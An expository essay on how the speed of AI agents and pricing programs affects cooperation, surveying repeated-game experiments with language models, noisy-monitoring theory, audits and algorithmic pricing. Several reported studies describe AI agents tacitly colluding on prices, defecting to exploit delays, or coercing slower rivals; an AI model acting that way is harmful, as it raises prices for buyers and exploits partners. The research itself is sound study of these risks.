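| Chance of ending | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5, and tit-for-tat only if δ is at least 2/3, so cooperation can last at the two lower chances of ending but not at 75%. Gemini's cooperation collapsed at 75%, as theory predicts. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating at 75% and was extinct by the third phase, while Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. In a sample of the explanations that the models wrote for their moves in that run, 146 of Gemini's 148 mentioned the horizon, compared with three of GPT-4o mini's ten.

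Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the rates depend partly on which opponents survived. GPT-4o mini's 95.7% rate comes from 194 moves. Both models are also small and now old. But the fall from 77% to 2% is too large for the opponents alone to explain.

Other studies find little response. Tewolde and colleagues tried δ of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in their prisoner's dilemma and saw no real difference. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes two earlier experiments. In one, pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates almost regardless of the chance of another round. In the other, GPT-4 did not respond to that chance either. By contrast, most of the models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99, in a game where agents decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to benefit another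 agent.

The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* requires a δ of only 0.5. All three values that Tewolde and colleagues tested were high enough, so theory gives no strong reason to expect a difference between them. The two studies that found a response to δ covered a much wider range. If models respond mainly when δ falls below the level cooperation requires, speeding up agents whose δ is already high enough would change little.

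### Announced endings

Yao and colleagues show that cooperation between agents can break down near a known last round. In their Cournot game, each of two agents chooses a quantity, and the more they choose in total, the less each unit is worth to both. In a single round, self-interest would lead each to choose 5, for a payoff of 25, while choosing 3.75 would give each about 28. Both agents started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed two rounds later, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75. Cooperation then lasted until round 9, when one agent raised its quantity to 4.5. In the last round, one agent chose 5.25, the exact best response to 4.5.

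Yao and colleagues model this as a steady decline, in which the weight an agent puts on the other's payoff shrinks in proportion to the share of rounds remaining. Their numbers fit that rule badly. With one round of ten left, the rule gives a weight of at most 0.1, but they calculate a weight of 0.6 from the agent's choice in round 9. The pattern looks more like that of Friedman and Oprea's students, who cooperated until shortly before the end and then stopped. The agents also had help cooperating, as the prompt for cooperative play in a companion game explained that mutual restraint would pay and recommended punishing a partner that took advantage.

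Other models don't cooperate less as the end of a game approaches. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a game where four players each choose how much of 20 tokens to put into a shared fund. People who play this game for ten rounds contribute less over time, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models gave more when the prompt described an indefinite game with a stated chance of continuing than when it described a fixed-length one, yet they did not cut their contributions even when told that a round was the last. Teo concludes that the models respond to the type of game and don't work backwards from its end. The paper is a working draft covering one family of older models, and Teo also cites a benchmark of twenty-five models by Affonso in which cooperation collapsed in the last round of a finite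 game.

Models seem to keep cooperating when they don't know which round is the last, as theory suggests. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played a 15-round prisoner's dilemma with a prompt that gave the current round number but nothing about the game's length. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round.

One result appears to be evidence that repetition does not promote cooperation at all. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play four games, either once or for ten rounds, with the number of rounds announced. Prompts gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, and the experiment varied what messages the agents could send. Pairs of cooperative agents always cooperated fully in the repeated games. In pairs with at least one selfish agent,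 cooperation was generally lower in the repeated games than in the single-round games.

However, Buscemi and colleagues used only the tenth round of the repeated games for this comparison. Both sides knew it was the last, so its shadow of the future was as short as in a single play, and the comparison cannot show how repetition affected the first nine rounds. Theory predicts equal cooperation in the two cases, but there was less in the tenth round. Cooperation fell even among selfish pairs in a game where cooperating is always the better move, so incentives can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps the history of the earlier rounds made the agents less cooperative.

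Extra rounds also don't correct a bad start by themselves. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds of several games, including one in which diners split a bill and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents ordered the cheap meal almost every time and earned a mean of 2.99 points each. With the same payoffs and number of rounds, groups of GPT-5.2 agents always ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00, exactly the score predicted for self-interested players in a one-off game. In groups that mixed models, gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

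None of these experiments varied speed. Each round is presented as text, so a model given a "10% chance of ending" gets the same prompt whether the rounds are a millisecond or a month apart. The experiments therefore test whether a higher δ brings more cooperation, but they don't show whether faster agents would have a higher δ. Testing that would require agents that trade for a fixed number of hours at different speeds, keep their records between sessions and can leave for another partner.

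### Delay in a simulated minute

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had language models play in simulated time, but varied the delay and not the pace of play. Two agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 simulated seconds through a server that tracked their moves and scores. An agent scored 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Every simulated second, each agent received the current state and the changes of the past 15 seconds, and could switch its move. Both agents ran on GPT-5-mini in some trials and on Claude Sonnet 4 in others.

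A change of move took effect after a fixed delay of between 0 and 20 seconds, and the other agent learned of it only then. With a 5-second delay, an agent that switches to defection at second 10 begins to profit at second 15. Its partner finds out then, but any retaliation takes effect at second 20 at the earliest. The defector therefore earns 5 points a second instead of 3 for at least 5 seconds, or for at least 20 seconds if the delay is 20 seconds.

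The prompt gave the length of the delay and told each agent to maximise its own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay. For both models, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates, rose and then fell, while mutual defection hardly changed.

Nishimoto and colleagues explain the U-shape by two opposing effects. A longer delay increases the gain from defecting because retaliation comes later. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent took the lack of retaliation as a sign of patience and then chose to defect. The agents also mostly played something close to tit-for-tat, so one defection could set off a chain of retaliation, and a long delay leaves fewer opportunities for such chains. Nishimoto and colleagues checked this explanation with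 a simple model in which an agent follows tit-for-tat with probability 0.8 or 0.9 and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay. The model reproduced the U-shape, but only for suitable values of its two parameters, so it shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't establish that it is correct.

The theory of reaction lags predicts the fall at moderate delays. The recovery is more doubtful, since Friedman and Oprea's students hardly cooperated when the lag was a quarter of the game or more, and the experiment's design may partly explain it. The agents saw only the last 15 seconds of history, so at a 20-second delay, the defection that provoked a retaliation was no longer visible when the retaliation arrived. This would make it harder for an agent to connect the two. A 60-second game also fits only two or three delays of that length, and Nishimoto and colleagues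 counted outcomes only in the last 20 seconds.

Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten trials for each delay. They prompted every agent to be highly agreeable, highly neurotic and not at all conscientious, and the agreeableness may explain why agents usually went back to cooperating soon after a defection. The clock was simulated, whereas in a live exchange the time a model takes to answer would add to the lag, and the lag would differ between models. Both agents in the experiment always had the same delay, although the paper's opening example is a robot that can reach a self-driving car in 1 millisecond and another robot in 50.

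## Why speed can destroy cooperation when observation is noisy

The case for speed assumed that each agent sees exactly what the other did, but often it can't. The retailer's agent learns how good a route time was only when the van arrives. If the van is late, the delivery agent may have sent a stale answer, or a water main may have burst. The retailer's agent must then decide whether to retaliate, even though the van could also have been late with an honest partner.

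A shorter action period still brings punishment sooner, but it leaves less evidence for each decision. Suppose cheating for an hour shifts the total delivery time by one standard deviation, or about as much as it typically varies by chance. The effect of cheating grows in proportion to time, while random variation grows only with the square root of time because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Over one second, the effect is therefore 3,600 times smaller than over an hour, but the noise is only 60 times smaller. The shift is then one sixtieth of a standard deviation, which is too small to reliably distinguish cheating from bad luck.

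Players could wait for more data before reacting. Whether this works depends on what kind of evidence arrives and whether they can avoid looking at it early.

### Good news and bad news

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, who separated the first three clocks, also showed that faster moves can hurt cooperation. In their model, neither player sees the other's moves, but both see events that occur at random times (a Poisson process). An event is bad news if cheating makes it more frequent, as with customer complaints, and good news if cheating makes it rarer, as with repeat orders.

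In the bad-news case, complaints arrive at rate λ while both players cooperate and at the higher rate μ while one cheats. As before, mutual cooperation gives each player π per unit of time, cheating adds g, mutual defection gives nothing, and players discount the future at rate r. After each complaint, the players switch to permanent defection with probability α. A lower α lets honest players cooperate for longer on average, but α must be high enough to deter cheating.

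If cooperating pays v per unit of time on average, after allowing for breakdowns, the relationship is worth v/r. Cheating earns an extra g per unit of time and brings μ − λ extra complaints, each of which destroys the relationship with probability α. Deterrence therefore requires α(μ − λ)v/r ≥ g. Honest players suffer false alarms too, and these cost them αλv/r per unit of time. When α is only just high enough to deter, that cost comes to g/(μ/λ − 1), so as the action period shrinks to zero the best payoff approaches

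v = π − g/(μ/λ − 1).

Since α can't exceed 1, this holds only if g is below (μ − λ)π/(r + λ). Otherwise even punishment after every complaint is too weak.

With π = 1, g = 0.5, λ = 1 and μ = 3 complaints an hour, and r = 0.1, the limit on g is about 1.8, and each player gets 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. False alarms destroy a quarter of the gains from cooperation. This payoff requires α = 1/30, so an honest pair lasts thirty hours on average. Players who are twice as patient can let twice as many complaints pass, so their relationship lasts sixty hours, but they also lose more when it ends, and their payoff is still 0.75. Better evidence would raise the payoff, to 0.94 if cheating made complaints ten times as frequent.

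Good news is much less effective than bad news at sustaining cooperation. Suppose repeat orders arrive three times an hour under cooperation and once an hour under cheating, so players can punish only when no order arrives. The probability of an hour without an order is 5% under cooperation and 37% under cheating, which makes it useful evidence of cheating. For a single second, the probabilities are 99.92% and 99.97%, so anyone who punishes a second without an order will punish an honest partner almost at once. With the same π, g and r, the best payoff is 0.92 if the players move every hour, 0.71 every half hour, and 0.23 every quarter of an hour. If they move more often than about every twelve minutes, they can't sustain any cooperation by punishing missing orders, however patient they are.

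Two fast agents that share a record of failures are therefore better able to sustain cooperation than two that share only a record of successes, even if both records contain the same number of events.

### Reporting results less often

Players can reduce the harm from false alarms by agreeing to see the evidence less often. This idea goes back to Lehrer and to Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom. *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) explains it with the payoffs from its own experiment. In each period, each player gets 15 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 20 and the cooperator gets 0. Both then see a signal that is bad with probability 1/4 if both cooperated and 1/2 otherwise.

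If players see the signal every period, cheating raises the chance of a bad signal by 1/4, which is also the chance of one when everyone is honest. Any punishment severe enough to cancel the cheater's gain of 5 therefore also lowers honest players' average payoff by 5 per period, from 15 to 10, however patient they are.

Now suppose they see the signals only once every T periods and consider punishment only if all T are bad. Cheating in any one period doubles the chance that all T are bad. The threat must again cost honest players 5, but it now deters cheating in all T periods, so they bear that cost once every T periods instead of every period. For very patient players, the payoff approaches 15 − 5/T, which is 14.5 when T is 10. Cheating twice within the T periods doubles the gain but quadruples the chance that all the signals are bad, so a threat that deters one cheat also deters several.

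This version of the rule is far too lenient to use. Honest players have about one chance in a trillion of producing twenty bad signals in a row, so the threat of punishment deters cheating only if the relationship is enormously valuable. With periods of 0.15 seconds, Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that players would need to expect more than 1,000 years together. A more practical rule, which Rahman proposed elsewhere, allows punishment when more than half of the signals in a block are bad, compared with an average of a quarter under honest play. It comes close to full cooperation and requires much less patience.

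In the earlier example, where the retailer checked route times against overnight records, delay did only harm. The records were conclusive, so waiting longer gave the cheater more time without improving the evidence. When the evidence is noisy, waiting longer still gives the cheater more time, but it also improves the evidence.

### When the evidence arrives continuously

Complaints and orders are separate events. Market prices, average delays and error rates are often closer to a continuous stream that moves a little all the time. For sellers who watch such a stream, Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007), proved a much harsher result. In their model, two firms choose how much of an identical good to supply, and neither sees the other's output. As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the highest profit they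 can sustain falls to what they would earn in a single play, provided that three conditions hold:

- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events;
- the firms can respond to it quickly;
- the public signal depends only on total supply, so it doesn't show which firm produced too much.

The best symmetric scheme is a price test. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a cut-off, then start a price war. When they decide more often, a firm gains less by cheating for one period, so each test can be more lenient. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that the chance of a false alarm in each test shrinks no faster than roughly the square root of the period's length. If the firms test a hundred times as often, each test is still at least about a tenth as likely to give a false alarm, so they face at least about ten times as many price wars in the same amount of time.

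The next table applies this kind of test to a two-move game with the payoffs used above (π = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.1 an hour). An hour's evidence separates cheating from bad luck by one standard deviation. Both players defect forever after a reading worse than a cut-off, which is the most lenient one that still deters cheating.

| Action period | Separation, in standard deviations | Best payoff | Average time to a false alarm |
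|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.5 | 0 | no cooperation |
| 4 hours | 2 | 0.99 | 1,050 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.95 | 185 hours |
| 10 minutes | 0.41 | 0.75 | 29 hours |
| 3 minutes | 0.22 | 0.37 | 6 hours |
| 1 minute | 0.13 | 0 | no cooperation |

With a twelve-hour action period, cooperation fails because punishment comes too late, and it would fail even with perfect monitoring. With a one-minute period, it fails because no cut-off both deters cheating and lets honest players earn anything. The best speed lies in between. Under perfect monitoring, halving the action period had the same effect as doubling patience. Under noisy monitoring, players approach full cooperation if they become more patient and keep the same action period, but lose it if they act faster and faster with the same patience.

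Fast firms would like to commit to judging each other only once an hour, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain why such an agreement fails when the firms can see the price in the meantime. Suppose two firms agree to judge the average price over two periods and start a price war if it is too low. A firm that sees a high price after the first period can overproduce in the second, and a firm that sees a low price can cut back to avoid the war. This makes overproducing in the first period less risky. It also becomes more attractive because the rival sees the same low price, wants to avoid a war, and will cut back too. Both firms reason this way. A single decision-maker would gain from the chance to react midway, but Sannikov and Skrzypacz attribute the collapse mainly to each firm's expectation that the other will help bring the price back up.

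This is why agents must not be able to see the information in a delayed report before the report is due. If two agents promise to review each other hourly but can both read the running total, they can still react to each other at any point within the hour.

In many games, players can punish a cheat without a price war by shifting profit from the cheater to the victim, which wastes nothing. The third condition rules this out because players can't tell who cheated. Sannikov and Skrzypacz imagine two firms that take turns as monopolist while the other produces nothing. To stop the idle firm from producing secretly, they agree that the monopolist keeps its turn for longer if the price drops. But then the monopolist benefits from a price drop, so it overproduces. Binding contracts for side payments fail for the same reason. The problem also arises in teams, where partners see only their joint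 output and each can secretly work less. Two AI agents face it when their operators can score only the finished product.

A cartel of companies producing lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, ran into this difficulty and overcame it. The companies first tried to collude by setting a target price. Prices fell, and the European executives blamed ADM, the American producer, which was overproducing. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output every month, and any company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. Monthly totals replaced the continuous stream of information, and the company figures showed who had cheated, so two of the three conditions no longer held.

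The impossibility result also depends on how cheating changes the signal. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, studied one long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived partners, where, again, nobody can punish one side by rewarding the other. If cheating shifts only the average of a continuous signal, cooperation disappears as periods shrink. If cheating also makes the signal more erratic, a patient player can achieve full efficiency. They call the case where only the average moves a "knife-edge", since even a small effect on the variance can change the conclusion. This is because frequent readings reveal a signal's variance much better than its trend. If stale route times made deliveries both early and late more often, the retailer's agent could detect them quickly, even if the average delay barely changed.

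### Detectability against patience

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, found a limit that applies to all these cases. In any equilibrium of a repeated game with noisy monitoring, and for any way of cheating,

gain from cheating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The gain is what a player would gain in the current round by cheating, averaged over the course of play. Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probabilities of the signals. It is the average of the squared proportional changes in those probabilities. Payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies over the course of play, which matters because rewards and punishments are variations in payoff. The bound holds whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects them all and tells each player what to do.

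The paper illustrates the bound with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Each player's move produces its own signal, which is correct with probability a. Detectability is (2a − 1)²/(a(1 − a)), which is about 7 when signals are 90% accurate, 0.17 at 60%, and 0.0016 at 51%. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the bound allows an average payoff of 0.99 when signals are 60% accurate, but rules out anything above 0.5 when they are 51% accurate.

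When the action period Δ shrinks and the signal is a continuous stream, less information arrives in each period, so detectability per period shrinks in proportion to Δ. The discounting per period, 1 − δ, is approximately rΔ, so it shrinks in the same proportion. The ratio of detectability to discounting, which determines whether the bound is restrictive, therefore stays constant. If an hour's evidence about each player separates cheating from honesty by one standard deviation and r is 0.1 an hour, the ratio is about 10 whether the period is a minute, a second or a microsecond.

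When the ratio is constant, the general bound neither rules out cooperation at high speed nor guarantees it. Sugaya and Wolitzky call this limit an edge case that depends on details, such as whether the evidence identifies the cheater. In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's model it doesn't, and cooperation collapses. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma above with very short periods, each player has a separate signal, and cooperation survives if players are patient enough. A payoff of 0.9 requires a ratio of at least 2, and a ratio of about 340 is certainly enough. With the evidence just described, these ratios correspond to relationships that last two hours and two weeks on average. Neither duration gets shorter when the players move faster.

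This argument assumes that evidence arrives at a fixed hourly rate, however fast the agents trade. If every exchange instead produces fresh evidence, detectability per round stays the same while δ rises, so speed helps, much as it does under perfect monitoring. Suppose the retailer's agent can score each route time separately, with independent errors. At twenty exchanges a minute, it collects 1,200 noisy scores an hour, and a few hundred of them easily reveal cheating that is hard to detect from one. If the only evidence is one van an hour, the other 1,199 exchanges add no evidence. The effect of speed therefore depends on whether evidence grows with rounds or with hours, and the same is true for the length of a relationship.

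### Noisy games in the laboratory

The theory predicts, oddly, that cooperation should be highest at a middling speed. *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a 2012 discussion paper by Bigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment designed to test this. Ninety-six students at Tilburg University played in pairs, as firms that each produced 3 or 4 units. Players saw only the price, which was 12 minus total output, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 1.3. On average, each player earned 2 points a period when both produced 3 units and nothing when both produced 4. When only one produced 4, that player earned 4 points and the other lost 1.

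Players could change output every one, two or three periods, and the game had a 90%, 82% or 74% chance, respectively, of continuing after each decision. In theory, collusion is possible only in the two-period version. It is fragile even there, because the cut-off price must lie between 4.76 and 5.06. With a cut-off at the bottom of that range, honest players would still set off a punishment after about 9% of their decisions.

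Over the whole experiment, players chose the cooperative output 24.7% of the time with an action period of one, 25.4% with two and 20.5% with three. None of the differences was statistically significant.

But the pattern changed over the seven games that each student played with different partners. In the early games, the fastest version had the most cooperation. Cooperation then declined significantly in the fastest and slowest versions but not in the middle one, so the middle version led by the last games. Across the last four games, its lead was significant over the slowest version but not over the fastest. Cooperating in the opening period became more profitable with experience only in the middle version.

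Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players immediately understand why quick punishment helps but need experience to learn the harm false alarms cause. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each version had only four independent groups, and the comparison most relevant to fast agents, between the fastest and middle versions, is the one that was not statistically significant.

An experiment by Evdokimov and Rahman, available as a draft from August 2014, gives a reason to doubt the benefits of delay. Their 248 students at the University of Minnesota played the game with payoffs of 15, 20, 0 and 2 in periods of 0.15 seconds. The game had a 1 in 700 chance of ending after each period. Some pairs saw the public signal in real time, and others saw it only at the end of each block of 100 periods, or 15 seconds. According to the theory, pairs could jointly earn at most 20 points a period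 with real-time viewing, but more than 29 with delayed viewing.

Delay lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points, from 56%, and cut the average payoff by 1.25 points, from 9.9. A pilot with 66 other students and somewhat different rules also found that delay reduced earnings. Most of the difference arose at the start, and once Evdokimov and Rahman controlled for the players' first moves, the effect of delay was no longer significant. Players who could not watch the signal seem to have been less willing to begin by cooperating, and formulas for the efficient timing of punishment do not take this into account.

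In some sessions, players told each other before each block how often they intended to cooperate and how they would respond if the signal ended above or below a number they named. This communication raised cooperation by 11 percentage points. With communication and no delay, average payoffs exceeded the theoretical maximum for players who react only to public signals. Programs could easily exchange such statements, and could perhaps show each other the rule they would follow, but stating a threshold also shows a partner how much it can cheat without being punished.

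Slowing the game to one second per period had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence about speed than it may appear, because the slow version gave people more time to think but kept the same signal and the same chance of ending in each period. It therefore didn't change the two quantities the theory depends on, which are the amount of evidence per decision and the weight of the next round.

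The experiments also differed in what they changed. Bigoni and colleagues varied how long players had to keep their output fixed, which forced them to wait. Evdokimov and Rahman varied when players saw the signal and left them to work out a sensible way to use a block of delayed results. People may not think of a rule such as "punish if more than half are bad", but a programmer could write it into an agent. The potential benefit of delay may therefore be easier to realise with software, though neither experiment tested this.

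### What agents can see in a log

Programs can keep complete logs of what they send and receive, and for some actions these logs provide perfect monitoring. A log can record the price an agent quoted, the time of a payment, or whether a file arrived. If two agents cooperate only over such actions, and both can read an authentic record, the reversal described here doesn't apply to them.

A log of messages reveals much less about quality. The retailer's agent can record that a route time arrived within three seconds and in the right format, but a stale answer would pass both checks. Effort is even harder to observe. A supplier could run a smaller model or skip a verification step, and the output would often be just as good, so the only sign would be a slightly higher error rate. Logs of the supplier's internal work would help, but the supplier usually controls them.

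Even when the act is clear, the retailer can't be sure whether a bad answer came from a trick or a broken database. Deterrence doesn't strictly require it to know, because deterrence works as long as cheating makes bad answers more frequent. But every honest failure that looks like cheating adds to λ, which means more false alarms when both agents are honest.

Random audits can turn this kind of noise into much better evidence. Suppose the retailer's agent occasionally recomputes an answer at a random moment and both sides see the result. If honest answers always pass and stale ones always fail, then λ is zero, and the formula for bad news gives the full payoff π whenever g is below μπ/r. Because g and π are equal for the two agents, audits only need to happen more often than relationships end. If relationships end about once an hour, a little more than one audit an hour is enough to protect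 1,200 exchanges. If one honest answer in ten fails its audit by accident, false alarms reduce each side's payoff by g/9, or about 11% of the gains from cooperation. The agents also learn from an audit whose answer failed, which the sellers in the continuous-price model could never learn.

This works only for tasks that someone can check afterwards with reasonable effort. A route is easy to recompute, but judging whether a negotiating agent tried hard enough for its client may cost more than the job was worth.

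### Traders that learn from noisy prices

Equilibrium theory describes what players could sustain, but learning programs may behave differently. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which several speculators have private information about an asset. The speculators are reinforcement-learning programs, which try actions and come to favour those that have been profitable. Heavy trading moves the price and reveals the information, so speculators profit by trading cautiously, but each would gain by trading more while the others hold back. The programs earned more than competitive profits without any agreement or communication, and prices became less efficient as a result.

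In a 2023 abstract, Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two ways in which this happens. The first is the threat of punishment. The programs hold back until the price suggests that someone has traded too aggressively. This is close to the test that Sannikov and Skrzypacz analysed, so noise should weaken it. The second is biased learning, which requires no threat. A program might try an aggressive trade, lose money because of a random price movement, and then avoid such trades even though they are profitable on average. If all the programs learn the same bias, they all trade cautiously, and each profits from the others' caution.

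Noise should not weaken this second route and may even strengthen it, because misleading losses create the bias. The theory of imperfect monitoring therefore rules out only high joint profits that depend on retaliation, and learning agents in noisy markets may still earn them in other ways. A regulator who made signals noisier or reactions slower would do little against programs that aren't deterring one another.

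In the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion". He asks how there can be a secret agreement when Dou and colleagues rule out agreement, communication and intent. His objection has some force for biased learning, where nothing resembles a bargain, but less for price triggers, which fit the usual meaning of tacit collusion. The paper by Dou and colleagues was still under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, and its evidence comes from simulated markets.

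In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) also found that noise affects learning programs in ways that theory doesn't predict. The programs repeatedly decided whether to join an attack on a currency or similar asset, which succeeds only if enough others join. They had to coordinate without being able to reward or punish one another for earlier rounds. When private information was inaccurate, the programs attacked less readily than the equilibrium predicts but more readily than people do in comparable experiments. They also sometimes coordinated on signals unrelated to the asset's value. Yang attributes these deviations to how the programs learn. Each program estimates an action's payoff by averaging past results, which depended on what the other programs were doing while they were still learning too.

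## Pricing algorithms: sustained high prices and price wars

Pricing is the best-documented case of automated agents that compete repeatedly, and any cooperation between the sellers comes at the buyers' expense. Prices are among the easiest moves to observe in a repeated game, because a seller's program can read a rival's price from a web page quickly and with almost no noise. False alarms are therefore a smaller problem than they are for agents that trade forecasts.

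### One price cut and an instant match

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 600 litres an hour at a profit of 10 cents a litre, or €60 an hour. Station A cuts its price by 2 cents and takes half of station B's customers. It now sells 900 litres an hour at a profit of 8 cents a litre, or €72 an hour. If B's manager takes ten hours to notice, the cut earns A an extra €120 in that time.

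If B uses a program that matches the cut within a minute, A gains only 20 cents. Each station then sells 600 litres an hour again, but at a margin of 8 cents, so A makes €12 an hour less than before the cut. This cancels the gain after one more minute, and A's loss then grows for as long as the low price lasts. A manager who foresees this will not cut the price.

Trying a higher price costs a seller little if its rival's program also matches increases. If A adds 2 cents and loses half its customers, it makes €36 an hour until B follows. That costs A €240 if B takes ten hours, but only 40 cents if B takes a minute. Afterwards each makes €72 an hour, provided drivers buy as much petrol as before.

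B makes €48 an hour by matching the cut and would make €30 if it didn't respond. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguishes this kind of selfish response from costly punishment, in which a firm gives up profit now to discipline a rival, and doubts whether the selfish response counts as punishment. Matching is hard to condemn because a firm with no interest in keeping prices high would also match a cut.

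### Programs that learn to retaliate

Programs can also learn to retaliate by trial and error, without anyone writing a matching rule. The standard example is a 2020 study by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who let Q-learning programs set prices against each other. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and after each choice it revises the estimate for the price it used.

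Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs learned to collude tacitly without being told to. The programs charged high prices, answered a price cut with a limited period of low prices, and then gradually raised prices again. *Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2022) quotes Calvano and colleagues as saying that this held when costs or demand differed between firms and when the number of firms changed.

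*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the same simulated market and collects several objections to this result. Other researchers found that the programs also punish price increases, even after learning prices below the competitive level. More advanced programs have earned more than Q-learning without colluding. Programs trained in one environment stopped colluding when researchers moved them to another.

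The last objection matters because training takes so long. Conjeaud and colleagues let each program update its price a million times, which would take 114 years at one update an hour and twelve days at one a second. Under their standard settings, a program still picks more than a third of its prices at random after 100,000 updates. Few shops could afford to set so many random prices for real customers, and if collusion doesn't survive a move from simulation to the market, a firm can't easily avoid that cost by training its program in simulation first.

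Language models may need much less practice. The two Gemini Pro agents in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game reached the collusive output within five rounds. Their training data presumably included the theory of such games. The result is limited evidence about shops, since the agents chose quantities instead of prices and played a very simple game, but it weakens the argument that programs would take impractically long to learn to collude.

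### A faster firm's standing rule

Prices can stay high without both firms learning to retaliate. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study firms that can change their prices at different speeds. Suppose one firm changes its price every Sunday and the other every hour. The fast firm soon responds to the slow firm's price with its own most profitable price, which is lower when the slow firm's price is lower. A price cut therefore wins the slow firm fewer customers than it would if the fast firm didn't respond, so the slow firm posts a higher price, and the fast firm can then charge more as well. Neither firm is colluding, since each chooses the price that is most profitable for it at the time.

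In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), the fast firm also commits to a rule and leaves it running while the slow firm makes many pricing decisions. The next table gives the paper's example of two firms with similar products and no production costs. In the second and third rows, the fast firm reacts instantly.

| | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
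|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, ordinary competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Speed advantage only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed advantage and a lasting rule | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, the fast firm's rule is to charge 1.93 as long as the slow firm charges 2.15, and otherwise to charge whatever is most profitable given the slow firm's price. If the slow firm refuses, its best price is 1.14, and the fast firm responds with 1.05. The slow firm earns 0.76 either way, so it gains nothing by refusing. Brown and MacKay call this coercion. In this example, buyers are slightly worse off than under full collusion.

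The slow firm considers only the current period, so the discount factor plays no part in its decision. High prices last only because the fast firm is bound by its own pricing rule. If it could break the rule, then once the slow firm had posted 2.15, it could drop its price to 1.38 and earn about 1.44 instead of 1.21. The slow firm would foresee this and never post 2.15. In the earlier case of the delivery company's fast agent and the retailer's clerk, nothing stopped the fast agent from cheating, so the clerk's slow reaction time prevented cooperation.

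It is a strong assumption that a company is committed to its pricing program, since its managers can edit it. Brown and MacKay reply that firms rarely revise their pricing software, even when it changes prices many times a day, and their model allows for imperfect commitment.

A firm's speed matters here only relative to its rival's. A firm that reacts within 15 minutes to a rival that moves hourly has the same advantage as one that reacts within six hours to a rival that moves daily. With full commitment, the fast firm in the example earns more than its share of collusive profit if it can react within about the first half of the slow firm's period. If it reacts within about the first fifth, the slow firm's price rises above the collusive level.

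The slow firm doesn't need to know about the rule. In an extension, it sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts its price in whichever direction has raised its profits. Whenever it tries a lower price, the fast firm's program quickly lowers its own, so the cut brings in few customers and the slow firm learns to charge more. MacKay told WTOP (*What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more*, 2026) that the research did not examine which companies use the practice.

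### When both firms respond quickly

In Lamba and Zhuk's model, both firms set prices with fast programs that they can revise only occasionally. The simplest version has two prices, low (competitive) and high (monopoly), so a program can follow one of four rules: always low, always high, copy the rival, or do the opposite of the rival.

Suppose firm A's program always charges the low price. If firm B's program copies A's price, B earns the same for now as it would by always charging the low price, since both firms charge the low price either way. But when A can next revise its program, its best choice is to start at the high price and then copy B's price. Both programs then keep copying the high price. B therefore prefers copying, so a market in which both firms always charge the low price cannot last.

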